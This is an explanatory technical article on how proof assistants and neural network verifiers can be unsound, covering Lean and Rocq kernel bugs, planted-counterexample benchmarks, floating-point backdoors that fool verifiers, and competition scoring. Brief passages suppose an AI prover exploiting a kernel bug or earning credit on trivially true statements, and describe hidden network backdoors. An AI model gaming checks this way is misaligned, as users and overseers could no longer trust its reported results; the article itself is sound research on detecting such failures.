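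OpenAI's Daniel Selsam then used the company's internal models to search for more bugs. The notes for Lean version 4.34.0, released on September 14, describe three further ways to prove False (Lean, 2026). None of them could arise from ordinary source code.

| Where the bug was | What went wrong | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| Nested types | The kernel dropped a parameter without checking it | An older version accepted the false proof |
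| Stored comparisons | An answer could depend on which comparisons the kernel had made before | Rejected both exploits |
| Separation of proofs and data | The kernel skipped a safeguard when it could not classify a term | Accepted the false proof |
| Memory management | A 32-bit counter overflowed | Unaffected |

The bug in the third row shows how a single missing check can make the whole logic inconsistent. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Otherwise one could extract 0 from one proof and 1 from another, and conclude that 0 = 1. The kernel had a safeguard against this, but applied it only to terms it identified as propositions. When it could not determine whether a term was a proposition, it treated the term as if it were not one instead of rejecting it.

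The memory bug was in Lean's runtime, not its logic. The runtime counts the references to each object so that it can free the object's memory when none remain. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could force the counter past its maximum and make the kernel use memory that Lean had already freed. The bug didn't affect nanoda because nanoda doesn't run on Lean's runtime.

Bugs outside the kernel can mislead users too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying blue checkmarks next to an implausibly short proof of Fermat's last theorem. The security firm had found a fault in the function that extracts substrings.

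All these exploits needed deliberate work, and most people who write their own Lean proofs have little reason to worry about them. But an AI system under pressure to deliver a proof might look for a kernel bug instead. By December 2026, Breitner had not seen any agent try this without being asked.

### Smaller kernels and second opinions

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, draws a different lesson from the Collatz episode. Lean's kernel contains complicated machinery for defining data types, and Paulson (2026) argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that it doesn't belong there. Isabelle's kernel starts from a few basic principles, and its developers derived recursive functions and data types from them outside the kernel. A mistake in that code may make a definition fail, but it can't produce a false theorem. Paulson admits that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, though he thinks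 it has had far fewer than some other systems.

He is also sceptical about second checkers, and writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker detected a soundness error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel. At least one case comes close. The Coq developers' list of critical bugs, *critical-bugs.md*, includes one that Enrico Tassi found by running Coq's separate checker, coqchk, on a large mathematical library. Coq had failed to save some of the conditions that prevent paradoxes between types, and the developers thought users could have exploited the gap by mistake. They fixed it in March 2014. The checker nanoda has also rejected several false proofs that Lean's kernel accepted, although people and AI models had built those proofs to expose bugs they already knew about.

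The Coq list supports Paulson's complaint about large kernels. The version 8.20 copy has about 50 fixed bugs and six open ones. One fast evaluation method confused True with False because it translated two different names into the same one. Another bug affected types with more than 256 constructors. Not all the listed bugs were in the kernel proper, and the developers considered many of them hard to trigger by accident. Rocq still has problems of this kind. VulnCheck's *rocq prover through universe checking state desynchronised after module close* describes a bug in versions up to 9.2.0 that yields a proof of False without added axioms. If a module switched off a safety check for itself, the check stayed off after the module ended, although Rocq reported that it was on again.

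Lean's developers have moved some way towards Paulson's position. They are simplifying the kernel, and Breitner has written a tool that rebuilds Lean's data types from five basic ones, with proofs that the results behave as they should. The tool catches both exploits of the stored-comparison bug. But the developers have also added more checkers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four besides its own kernel, and that one command runs them all.

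One of the four, con-leche, has a formal proof that it accepts only proofs that make sense in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of False if set theory is consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct, so the reasoning is partly circular. A kernel bug could in principle have let a mistake through, but the faulty proof would have had to hit that bug by accident or design. A more practical risk is that Lean's compiler or runtime might break a correct checker, as the memory bug shows. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would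 now have to affect both languages in the same way to go unnoticed.

### Rechecking the Riemann hypothesis

These tools got their biggest test when Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results from the first day. The exported proof was 61.6 GB. nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 threads, and con-leche accepted it in three minutes and 15 seconds on 64. lean4lean accepted all 175,187 modules after Sutherland raised a time limit for five of them. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they didn't support one kind of data type in it, so Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche.

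The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the proof and obtained the same export file. The checkers read only that file, which contains no runnable code, so a malicious program hidden in the source could not have interfered with them.

The communities also had to confirm that the proof was about the right statement, since a term could have been redefined somewhere in its 17 million lines. They stated the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Readers therefore only need to trust Mathlib's definitions, which experts in number theory had already examined, and can skip Alpöge's.

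### What the user still has to trust

Even a perfect checker only confirms that a conclusion follows from what somebody wrote down. In the railway example, clause 1 assumes that the sensor never fails. If the sensor can fail, a train can arrive while the barrier is up, even though the certificate is still valid. An SMT-based program verifier has the same weakness on a larger scale, because it translates code into formulas automatically, and a certificate for the formula doesn't rule out mistakes in the translation.

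A Lean statement can differ from what its writer meant because every Lean function must return a value for every input. For example, 2/0 is 0, and so is 2 − 3 in the natural numbers. Someone who writes "n − 3 + 3 = n" would expect it to hold for every n, but in Lean's natural numbers it fails at n = 2, where the left side is 3. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) presents automatic checks for such problems in the theorem collections that researchers use to test AI provers. Other statements become trivially true, and an AI system can then get credit for proving them. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis explicitly excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics but needs one in Lean.

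A Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, with its Lean counterpart, and reports that the two don't correspond. An AI system translating an argument into Lean is usually asked to produce something that compiles, so it may replace a faulty step with a different one that works. The formal theorem can then be correct even if the written argument is not. People who want to learn from the paper or reuse one of its steps still have to check the written argument themselves.

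Xena recommends several tests before relying on AI-written Lean code, including comparing statements, as the communities later did for the Riemann hypothesis. As of November 12, 2026, nobody had done these tests systematically for OpenAI's papers.

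## Neural network verifiers tested on problems with known answers

Few neural network verifiers produce proof certificates, so users usually have to take an UNSAT verdict on trust. Testers can still try the tools on problems with known answers, as the fuzzing teams did with Z3 and cvc5, but it is difficult to find problems that are hard enough. If a false property has an obvious counterexample, every tool finds it and returns SAT, so the test doesn't show whether the tool's proofs are sound. A tool may wrongly return UNSAT when the counterexample is hard to find, but then the testers probably don't know about it either.

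The α,β-CROWN team proposed the vision-transformer problems in VNN-COMP. It removed most problems for which a standard attack found a counterexample, as well as those that a basic verifier could already prove, and warns that the remaining problems may not reveal soundness bugs. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 a tool called ACT came first on this benchmark by returning UNSAT on all 200 problems, while second-placed α,β-CROWN proved 123. No entrant found a counterexample to any of the 200. The verifier Marabou also had a perfect score on these problems in 2023, and its proofs turned out to be unsound, though ACT's result may still be a real advance.

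### How SoundnessBench hides a counterexample

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem by training networks to make a mistake at an input the researchers choose. The networks are classifiers, which compute a score for each label and predict the label with the highest score. The property to be verified is robustness, which means that the network should still predict the correct label y for an input x₀ when each number in x₀ changes by at most ε. The permitted inputs form a box around x₀.

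For each false property, the team picks a random input x′ in this box and a wrong label t, and trains the network to predict t at x′. Most verifiers begin with a quick attack before they attempt a proof. The usual one, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the box and repeatedly moves in the direction that most reduces the correct label's lead. If PGD finds x′, the verifier returns SAT and never runs the code that the team wants to test. So the team also has to train the network to classify almost every other point in the box correctly.

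Training minimises a number called the loss, which here is the sum of two parts, one for each aim. The first part makes x′ a counterexample:

L₁ = average of max{0, f_y(x′) − f_t(x′) + λ} over the planted inputs

Here f_y is the score of the correct label and f_t is the score of the wrong one. (The published formula uses a different symbol for the input in the first score, apparently by mistake, since a counterexample depends on both scores at the same point.) The team set the margin λ to 0.01. If the correct label scores 2.000 and the wrong one 2.004, the loss is 0.006, and training keeps raising the wrong label's score. Once the wrong label leads by 0.01, the loss is 0 and training stops widening the lead. A standard loss would keep widening it, which would make x′ easier for an attack to find. In an experiment with one architecture in four settings, an average of 5.8 to 10 out of ten counterexamples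 stayed hidden with the margin objective, and at most 1.2 without it.

The second part makes the network resist attacks:

L₂ = average of CE(f(x₀ + δ), y) over all inputs x₀ and all changes δ in the window W

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far the network is from confidently predicting the right label. In each round of training, PGD searches for the change δ that does the most damage at each x₀. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the newest δ, but correcting the network for that δ often made it fail at one from an earlier round. The team therefore trained on a sliding window of every δ from the last 300 rounds. With a window of one or ten rounds, no counterexample stayed hidden.

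The data are random points with 10, 25 or 75 numbers each and one of two random labels. The team trained 26 networks in nine architectures, including convolutional networks and small vision transformers. Each network came with ten planted counterexamples and ten ordinary problems, so that developers could not assume every property was false. After training, the team attacked the networks much harder, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and a second tool called AutoAttack. It discarded any counterexample these attacks found, which left 206 of the original 260.

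The surviving counterexamples lie very close to inputs that the network classifies correctly. The team measured this on two networks, whose boxes extended 0.5 and 0.2 in each direction. On average, changing each number in x′ by less than 0.001 was enough to restore the right label.

### The bugs it exposed

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the benchmark with a limit of 100 seconds per problem. They tested α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes, because branch and bound can split either the input region or the neurons. They also tested two versions of Marabou, since only the 2023 version could handle the transformers. The verifiers gave false proofs on three kinds of network:

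| Verifier | Average pooling (20 planted) | Tanh (18 planted) | Transformer (20 planted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou 2023 | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou 2024 | 0 | 0 | Not supported |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | Not supported |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both compute their bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which mishandled average pooling. An average-pooling layer slides a window across its input and outputs the average of the numbers inside. The stride is the distance the window moves each time. If the window covers two numbers and the stride is also two, a row of four numbers gives two averages, one for each half. If the stride is one, the windows overlap and there are three averages. auto_LiRPA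 assumed that the stride always equalled the window size. When it didn't, the library computed unsound bounds without any warning.

Only the planted counterexamples exposed this bug. Comparing the two verifiers would not have, because both gave the same false proofs in their neuron-splitting modes. The benchmark team passed its test cases to auto_LiRPA's developers, who fixed the library, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Huan Zhang, who co-authored the benchmark, also co-leads the team behind α,β-CROWN, one of the two verifiers.

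Marabou's developers suspect that its false proofs come from the way it uses Gurobi's quadratic programming engine, but nobody has found the exact cause. The 2024 version gave no false proofs on the tanh networks, but it also didn't prove any of the ordinary tanh properties, so the bug could still be there.

Developers who have a failing example still need to find the fault, which is easier when the network is small. DelBugV, the debugging aid by Elsaleh and Katz, shrinks the network while checking that the verifier still gives a wrong answer. It starts from a problem on which two verifiers disagree and runs the network on the proposed counterexample to see which verifier is wrong. It then uses the other verifier as the reference for the smaller networks. SoundnessBench can supply the failing example that DelBugV needs.

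### Logic formulas turned into networks

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built a second benchmark, SAT ReLU, without training any networks. He generated 100 random logic formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without, and translated each into a network. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables, and each clause lists three alternatives.

The translation treats 1 as true and 0 as false. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only if a and b are false and c is true. A neuron that computes ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 for the other seven assignments. If the network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all such neurons, it equals 1 only when every clause holds.

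The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the formula, so the network needs a second output that is positive whenever an input is neither 0 nor 1. Two neurons per variable are enough, because ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The verifier looks for an input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so the right verdict is known before any verifier runs.

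### Results at the 2026 competition

The 2026 competition used both benchmarks. Its version of SoundnessBench is a new set of 60 problems on two networks. Each problem has about 12,000 input numbers, compared with at most 75 in the original benchmark. The results of the main entrants were as follows:

| Tool | SAT ReLU: proofs (of 50) | SAT ReLU: counterexamples (of 50) | SAT ReLU: penalised | SoundnessBench: proofs | SoundnessBench: counterexamples | SoundnessBench: penalised |
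|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

A tool loses points for a false proof, which occurs when it returns UNSAT and another entrant supplies a valid counterexample. It also loses points if it returns SAT with an invalid counterexample or none, so a penalty does not always mean that the tool produced a false proof.

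α,β-CROWN, whose own team proposed SoundnessBench, was penalised for only one answer in the regular track, on problem 33. It almost certainly returned SAT without a valid counterexample, rather than giving a false proof. An UNSAT answer could have lost points only if someone else had found a valid counterexample. The organisers would then have listed the correct answer as SAT, but they list it as unknown.

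NeuralSAT's eight penalties are harder to interpret because the published table marks two different errors with the same red cross. α,β-CROWN found a valid counterexample to each of the eight properties, so NeuralSAT was wrong if it returned UNSAT. But it would also have lost points for returning SAT with an invalid counterexample. The organisers have released each tool's result files, which should show which error NeuralSAT made in each case.

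The running times suggest that the eight errors have a common cause. α,β-CROWN took at least 27 seconds to find each counterexample that NeuralSAT missed, but only 20 or 21 seconds to find each of the 13 that both tools found. Perhaps NeuralSAT had trouble with one of the two networks.

α,β-CROWN was the only entrant with a valid counterexample for two of the eight problems. If NeuralSAT returned UNSAT on those two, it would have received full points for them had α,β-CROWN not taken part. The organisers did not score the tools against the known answers in 2026, although Ladner and colleagues write that they will explore doing so. Until the organisers use the known answers, a benchmark with planted counterexamples can catch a false proof in the competition only if some entrant finds a counterexample, which defeats much of the benchmark's purpose.

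On SAT ReLU, the penalised answers from CORA and SuperSimple were all for formulas that have a solution, so these too could be false proofs or bad counterexamples. Agate received another 42 penalties, at least partly because of its counterexample bug.

The perfect scores on SAT ReLU are weaker evidence of soundness than they look. Only the 50 formulas with solutions can expose a false proof, and their solutions were easy to find. Even n2v, which proved none of the other 50 properties, found every solution in under 0.4 seconds. A verifier that finds a counterexample so quickly may never compute the bounds that could have led to a false proof. The planted inputs in SoundnessBench were better hidden, but α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still found most of them, so both benchmarks mainly tested how well these two tools search for counterexamples.

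### Checking the bounds instead of the verdict

In *Detecting Unsoundness in Neural Network Verifiers via Concrete-Abstract Consistency* (2026), Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui proposed a different test, which doesn't require knowing whether the property is true. The tester runs the network on sampled inputs and checks whether each neuron's value stays within the range the verifier computed for it. A single value outside its range proves that the verifier made a mistake.

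The faulty subtraction rule from the first section shows why this can work better than looking for counterexamples. The broken verifier gave y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(1 − x) the range [0, 1] for x between 0 and 2. Only a quarter of these inputs are counterexamples to the false claim that y is never negative. Three-quarters expose the faulty range, because y equals x when x is above 1 and so leaves the range there too. The check would reveal the bug even if the property were true, for example if the user had asked whether y is always at least −1.

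In a large network, the check covers every neuron whose range the tester can see, so it can reveal a mistake in an early layer even if the mistake doesn't affect the final verdict. It would probably work well for bugs like the one in average pooling, where the library applied the wrong rule to a whole layer. It is less likely to catch ranges that are only slightly too narrow, because a neuron may reach its extreme values on very few inputs. It also can't detect errors outside the bound calculation, such as a branch-and-bound search that skips a subproblem or a parser that misreads the property.

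ACT, which Sui helped to develop, includes this check, according to Ladner and colleagues. The tool still received ten penalties in the regular track, though the tables don't show how many of them, if any, were for false proofs. The check also can't confirm that ACT's 200 vision-transformer proofs are correct, because inputs it didn't sample could still fall outside the bounds.

### How much a clean result is worth

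Both benchmarks are open to the objection that nobody would deploy their networks. Zhou and colleagues reply that fuzzers also find real bugs with artificial inputs, and that larger networks would make the test less useful because the verifiers would run out of time before making a mistake. The average-pooling bug supports their argument, since the same faulty code would have run on any network with overlapping pooling windows. But a benchmark can only expose bugs in the kinds of layers its networks contain, and Zhou and colleagues found no false proofs on the more common ReLU networks without pooling.

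More realistic test problems can come from existing networks. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) presents ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but is harder to verify. A verifier doesn't need to split a stable neuron into cases, because the neuron's input has the same sign throughout the region being checked. ReluSplitter replaces stable neurons with neurons whose inputs can take either sign. The harder problem has the same answer as the original, so its answer is known in advance only if someone has already solved the original.

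Developers can also learn the answers, or at least where to look for them. In the original SoundnessBench, every planted input lies very close to a corner of its box, because the team changed each number by at least 98% of the permitted amount. A box with ten inputs has only 1,024 corners, so a developer who has read the paper could start an attack from each one. This would improve the tool's results without making its bounds more reliable. Developers have also seen SAT ReLU before, because it was already in use at the 2025 competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the planted inputs against any new attack added to a verifier, and training new networks with that attack if it finds them.

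A tool can also pass because it proves very little. PyRAT gave no false proofs on the average-pooling and tanh networks, but it also proved none of their ordinary properties. The absence of false proofs is better evidence of reliability on the plain convolutional networks, where PyRAT proved 12% to 25% of the ordinary properties, depending on the architecture.

Even a verifier that proves a lot can pass the benchmark with a serious bug. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran them on four of the convolutional networks. In one experiment, they had to narrow the ranges that the verifiers worked with by at least 26%, and on one network by almost half, before either tool gave a false proof. In another, they made the verifiers discard a random share of the new subproblems at each step of branch and bound. The benchmark first detected this when the share reached 38%,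 so a verifier that ignored a third of its subproblems would probably have passed. The likely reason is that the verifiers' bounds on these networks are so loose that a moderate error still leaves the bounds too wide to prove anything.

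## Networks verified in exact arithmetic and run in floating point

A verifier with no programming mistakes can still approve a network that misbehaves, because most verifiers assume exact real numbers, while computers round most results. Some researchers use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the network in the proof and the program that runs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations.

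### Why the order of addition matters

Neural networks usually run in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2^53, about nine quadrillion, but only the even ones just above that. The computer rounds 2^53 + 1 down to 2^53, so (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 gives 0, while (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 gives 1.

Single precision, the default in the main machine learning libraries, keeps only 24 binary digits, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 rather than the 1 it gives in double precision.

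A neuron may add up hundreds of products, and the file that describes the network doesn't normally specify the order. The order depends on the processor and the software library, and a graphics chip may add many pairs at once. There are more than 34 million ways to group the additions of ten numbers.

The resulting errors are usually tiny, but they can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to each neuron's output. It computes x/(|x| + 1), which mathematically never decreases as x grows. In single precision, however, SoftSign is 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.9374999 at x = 15.000003, so a proof that the mathematical function never decreases does not hold for the program.

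### Rounding inside the verifier

Rounding can make a verifier wrong even about the network in exact arithmetic. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, showed this for MIPVerify, which turns verification into a problem for an optimisation solver. They built small networks in which two huge numbers cancel and leave a 1. The running network added the 1 last, so rounding did not erase it. The solver handled the terms in a different order, lost the 1 and reported no counterexample. The team tried 8,500 combinations of settings with three solvers, and all three were wrong every time.

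The team then used the same trick to hide a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. Slightly brightening one corner pixel made the network predict the wrong digit. MIPVerify reported that small changes could cause errors on 4.38% of the test images, the same as for the original classifier, but the true figure for the backdoored network was 100%.

Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence: changing every weight at random by at most one part in a billion before verification. This doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy, but the huge numbers no longer cancel exactly. The backdoor stops working in about half of cases. In a network where it still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images. The team suggests that a certifier could approve the altered network instead of the one the supplier submitted, but expects other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

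Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found images that violated MIPVerify's certificates without modifying the network. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just certify it, then searched nearby for an image that the running network classified differently. They tried 64 images with five ways of computing convolutions (the main operation in image classifiers) and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast but less accurate method, accounted for 32 of the 82. Both the solver and the network round their calculations in this experiment, so the results don't show which of them caused the failures.

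CROWN, a verifier that uses looser bounds, was harder to exploit. It certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove anything so close to the limit. However, Jia and Rinard exploited CROWN too when they designed the network themselves. They also warn against verifying a slightly larger region than necessary as a fix, since nobody knows in advance how large the safety margin has to be.

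### A valid proof about a different network

Developers can protect a verifier's own calculations from rounding errors by using interval arithmetic with outward rounding. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true value always lies between them. PyRAT uses this method, according to Murray.

Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity of the University of Szeged argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough. They distinguish between two kinds of soundness:

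- A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output that the network would have in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier itself calculates in floating point.
- A verifier is practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce in floating point, including on systems where the order of operations varies between runs.

They prove that the first does not imply the second for interval analysis and its variants, which are the methods that verifiers currently use to guarantee theoretical soundness. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a small example, which adds 2^53, 1 and 1 in double precision:

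| Order of addition | Result on the computer | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 2^53) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | Exactly 2^53 + 2 |

The exact sum is 2^53 + 2, and all three intervals contain it, so a verifier that uses any of these orders is theoretically sound. But if the verifier uses the last order and the deployed network uses the first, the verifier proves that the sum is exactly 2^53 + 2, while the network computes 2^53.

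The Szeged researchers used differences like this to build networks that behave normally in the environment the verifier assumes, but not in one that adds numbers in a different order or at a different precision. Moving such a network from a CPU to a GPU could be enough to change its behaviour. Testing it on the verifier's own machine probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because it behaves normally there. All the verifiers the researchers tested were vulnerable, so none of them is practically sound.

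The researchers also argue that practical soundness takes much more computation. If a verifier knows and follows the exact order of operations, its proof covers only that implementation. If the order can vary, the bounds have to hold for every possible order, and the number of orders grows exponentially with the number of terms in the sum.

### Whether honest suppliers have anything to worry about

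Most of these attacks need a supplier who designs the network to deceive the verifier. Murray tested whether rounding also undermines certificates for ordinary networks. The certifier in his experiments calculates a limit on how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. For example, if the correct label leads by 5 points and no permitted change to the image can reduce that lead by more than 3, the certifier declares the prediction robust. The certifier's developers had formally verified it, and it calculates with exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

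Murray first searched for any false certificates on three image classifiers run in single precision. He easily found 30 for each, but they covered changes to the image of at most about 0.000002, while the standard tests allow between 0.141 and 0.3. He then searched ordinary test images at the standard distances and found no false certificates.

Finally, Murray tampered with the three networks by adding large constants that would cancel in exact arithmetic. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those images, Murray found a permitted change that altered the prediction. He found 204 such images for the second network and 370 for the third, or 7.9% of the third network's certified images. His search could have missed others.

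These results suggest that rounding is a minor risk for ordinary networks in single precision, at least when the verifier uses loose bounds. The risk is larger for complete verifiers, which lack the margin that loose bounds provide. An attacker who controls only the inputs can search for images at the edge of what the verifier will certify, as Jia and Rinard did.

Borderline cases also occur when no attacker has designed the network to produce them. Manino and colleagues translated networks from two VNN-COMP benchmarks into C code and reran the known counterexamples. For two of the 208 false properties, none of the counterexamples still worked. The competition's numerical tolerance may partly explain this, and wrongly calling a property false is a safer mistake than wrongly calling it true.

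Lower precision makes the problem worse. When Murray ran the same three classifiers in a 16-bit format, the false certificates covered changes of up to about 0.009, thousands of times larger than in single precision. That is still well below the standard distances, but some hardware now uses 8-bit formats, where rounding is even coarser.

A user who trusts the supplier and runs the network in single or double precision can therefore probably treat rounding as a secondary concern. This doesn't work for a regulator or customer who uses verification to decide whether to trust an outside supplier, because a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic gives nearly the same results for Murray's original networks and the ones he tampered with.

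### What it costs to allow for rounding

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes GPUPoly, a verifier meant to cover every rounding mode and every order of operations. GPUPoly rounds its bounds outward and also moves the terms of each sum to the next number the computer can represent. This doubles the memory it needs and more than doubles the number of operations.

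Widening by one floating-point step per term might not always cover the rounding error. In double precision, adding ten 1s to 2^53 one at a time gives 2^53, while adding the 1s together first gives 2^53 + 10. If the tool widened only the eleven terms, it would allow for a difference of about 2, but the two results differ by 10.

The larger cost is that many true properties become impossible to prove, because the bounds get too wide. Murray compared GPUPoly with a certifier of his own, which calculates the limit for the ideal network and then subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and the tool certified:

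| Classifier | Murray's tool, exact arithmetic | Murray's tool, single precision | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.00 |

The two tools measure the size of a change differently, so the drop in each tool's own results is more informative than a comparison between them. GPUPoly certified almost nothing on four of the five networks once it allowed for single-precision rounding. Even a version that Murray modified to undercount the rounding lost at least 30% of its results on those four. His own tool lost under 2% on every network except CIFAR-10, where it lost about 23%. It also rejected every false certificate from his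 earlier experiments.

In double precision, neither tool lost any certificates when it allowed for rounding. An engineer with a small network could therefore avoid most of the loss by running it in double precision, if the hardware can handle the extra running time and memory use. In 16-bit precision, neither tool certified anything.

Murray's method handles only fairly simple networks so far. It doesn't cover combined operations or the specialised code that many accelerators run. He proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has formally verified.

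Szász reports that the Szeged group has built two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, with an algorithm that accounts for different orders of addition. He describes the approach as "uniquely capable" of bounding the errors that the group's backdoors exploit. In February 2026, the group was still preparing the work for publication, and his presentation doesn't include running times or how many properties the tools can prove.

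Another option is to avoid floating point in the network. Integer addition is exact as long as the result fits in the available bits, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas verify networks for integer-only processors by modelling the calculation bit by bit. But they pass the resulting problem to an optimisation solver, and such solvers usually calculate in floating point. The verifier could therefore make the kind of mistake that MIPVerify made, even if the network never rounds unexpectedly.

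### Verifying the program instead of the network

Software verifiers analyse the code that will run, including its rounding and order of operations. Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 small C programs with known answers, to test how well these verifiers handle neural networks. Some programs contain a single mathematical function or layer, and others contain a whole network with up to 170,000 parameters. For many of the simplest programs, the team found the right answer by trying every possible single-precision input.

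They gave eight software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time per program:

| Verifier | Correct | False proofs | False alarms | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

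On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. Most of the errors were false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but don't let a faulty program pass. Only PeSCo gave false proofs, all ten of them on networks that encode logic formulas and are built much like those in VNN-COMP's SAT ReLU benchmark.

Many of the false alarms involved functions such as exponentials and logarithms, which C programs normally take from a standard library. When the team included the source code of one such library, nearly all the wrong answers from CBMC and Pinaka on the affected programs disappeared.

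Network size is a harder obstacle. The two groups of programs from VNN-COMP use networks with at most a few hundred neurons. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 problems in one group, and the other seven tools solved none. No tool solved any of the 35 problems in the other group. For now, software verification is realistic mainly for single layers and very small networks, such as those on microcontrollers.

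The benchmark has improved the verifiers. Everyone on the benchmark team also helps develop ESBMC, whose 2023 version gave 295 wrong answers on these programs because it implemented a proof method called k-induction incorrectly. The developers discovered the error only after they released the first NeuroCodeBench. The 2024 version in the table gave no wrong answers. The 2025 version solved more problems (231) but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version gave no wrong answers but solved only 114.

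## How the VNN-COMP competition decides which verifier is right

When one neural network verifier reports that a property holds and another reports a counterexample, it has mostly been up to the organisers of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) to decide which is right. VNN-COMP grew out of a 2019 workshop and has run every year since 2020. Seven teams took part in 2023, and the 2026 ranking lists 13 tools. The official goal is to compare the tools' "scalability and speed", but the contest has also become one of the main ways developers learn that a rival's tool, or their own, is unsound.

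### The rules

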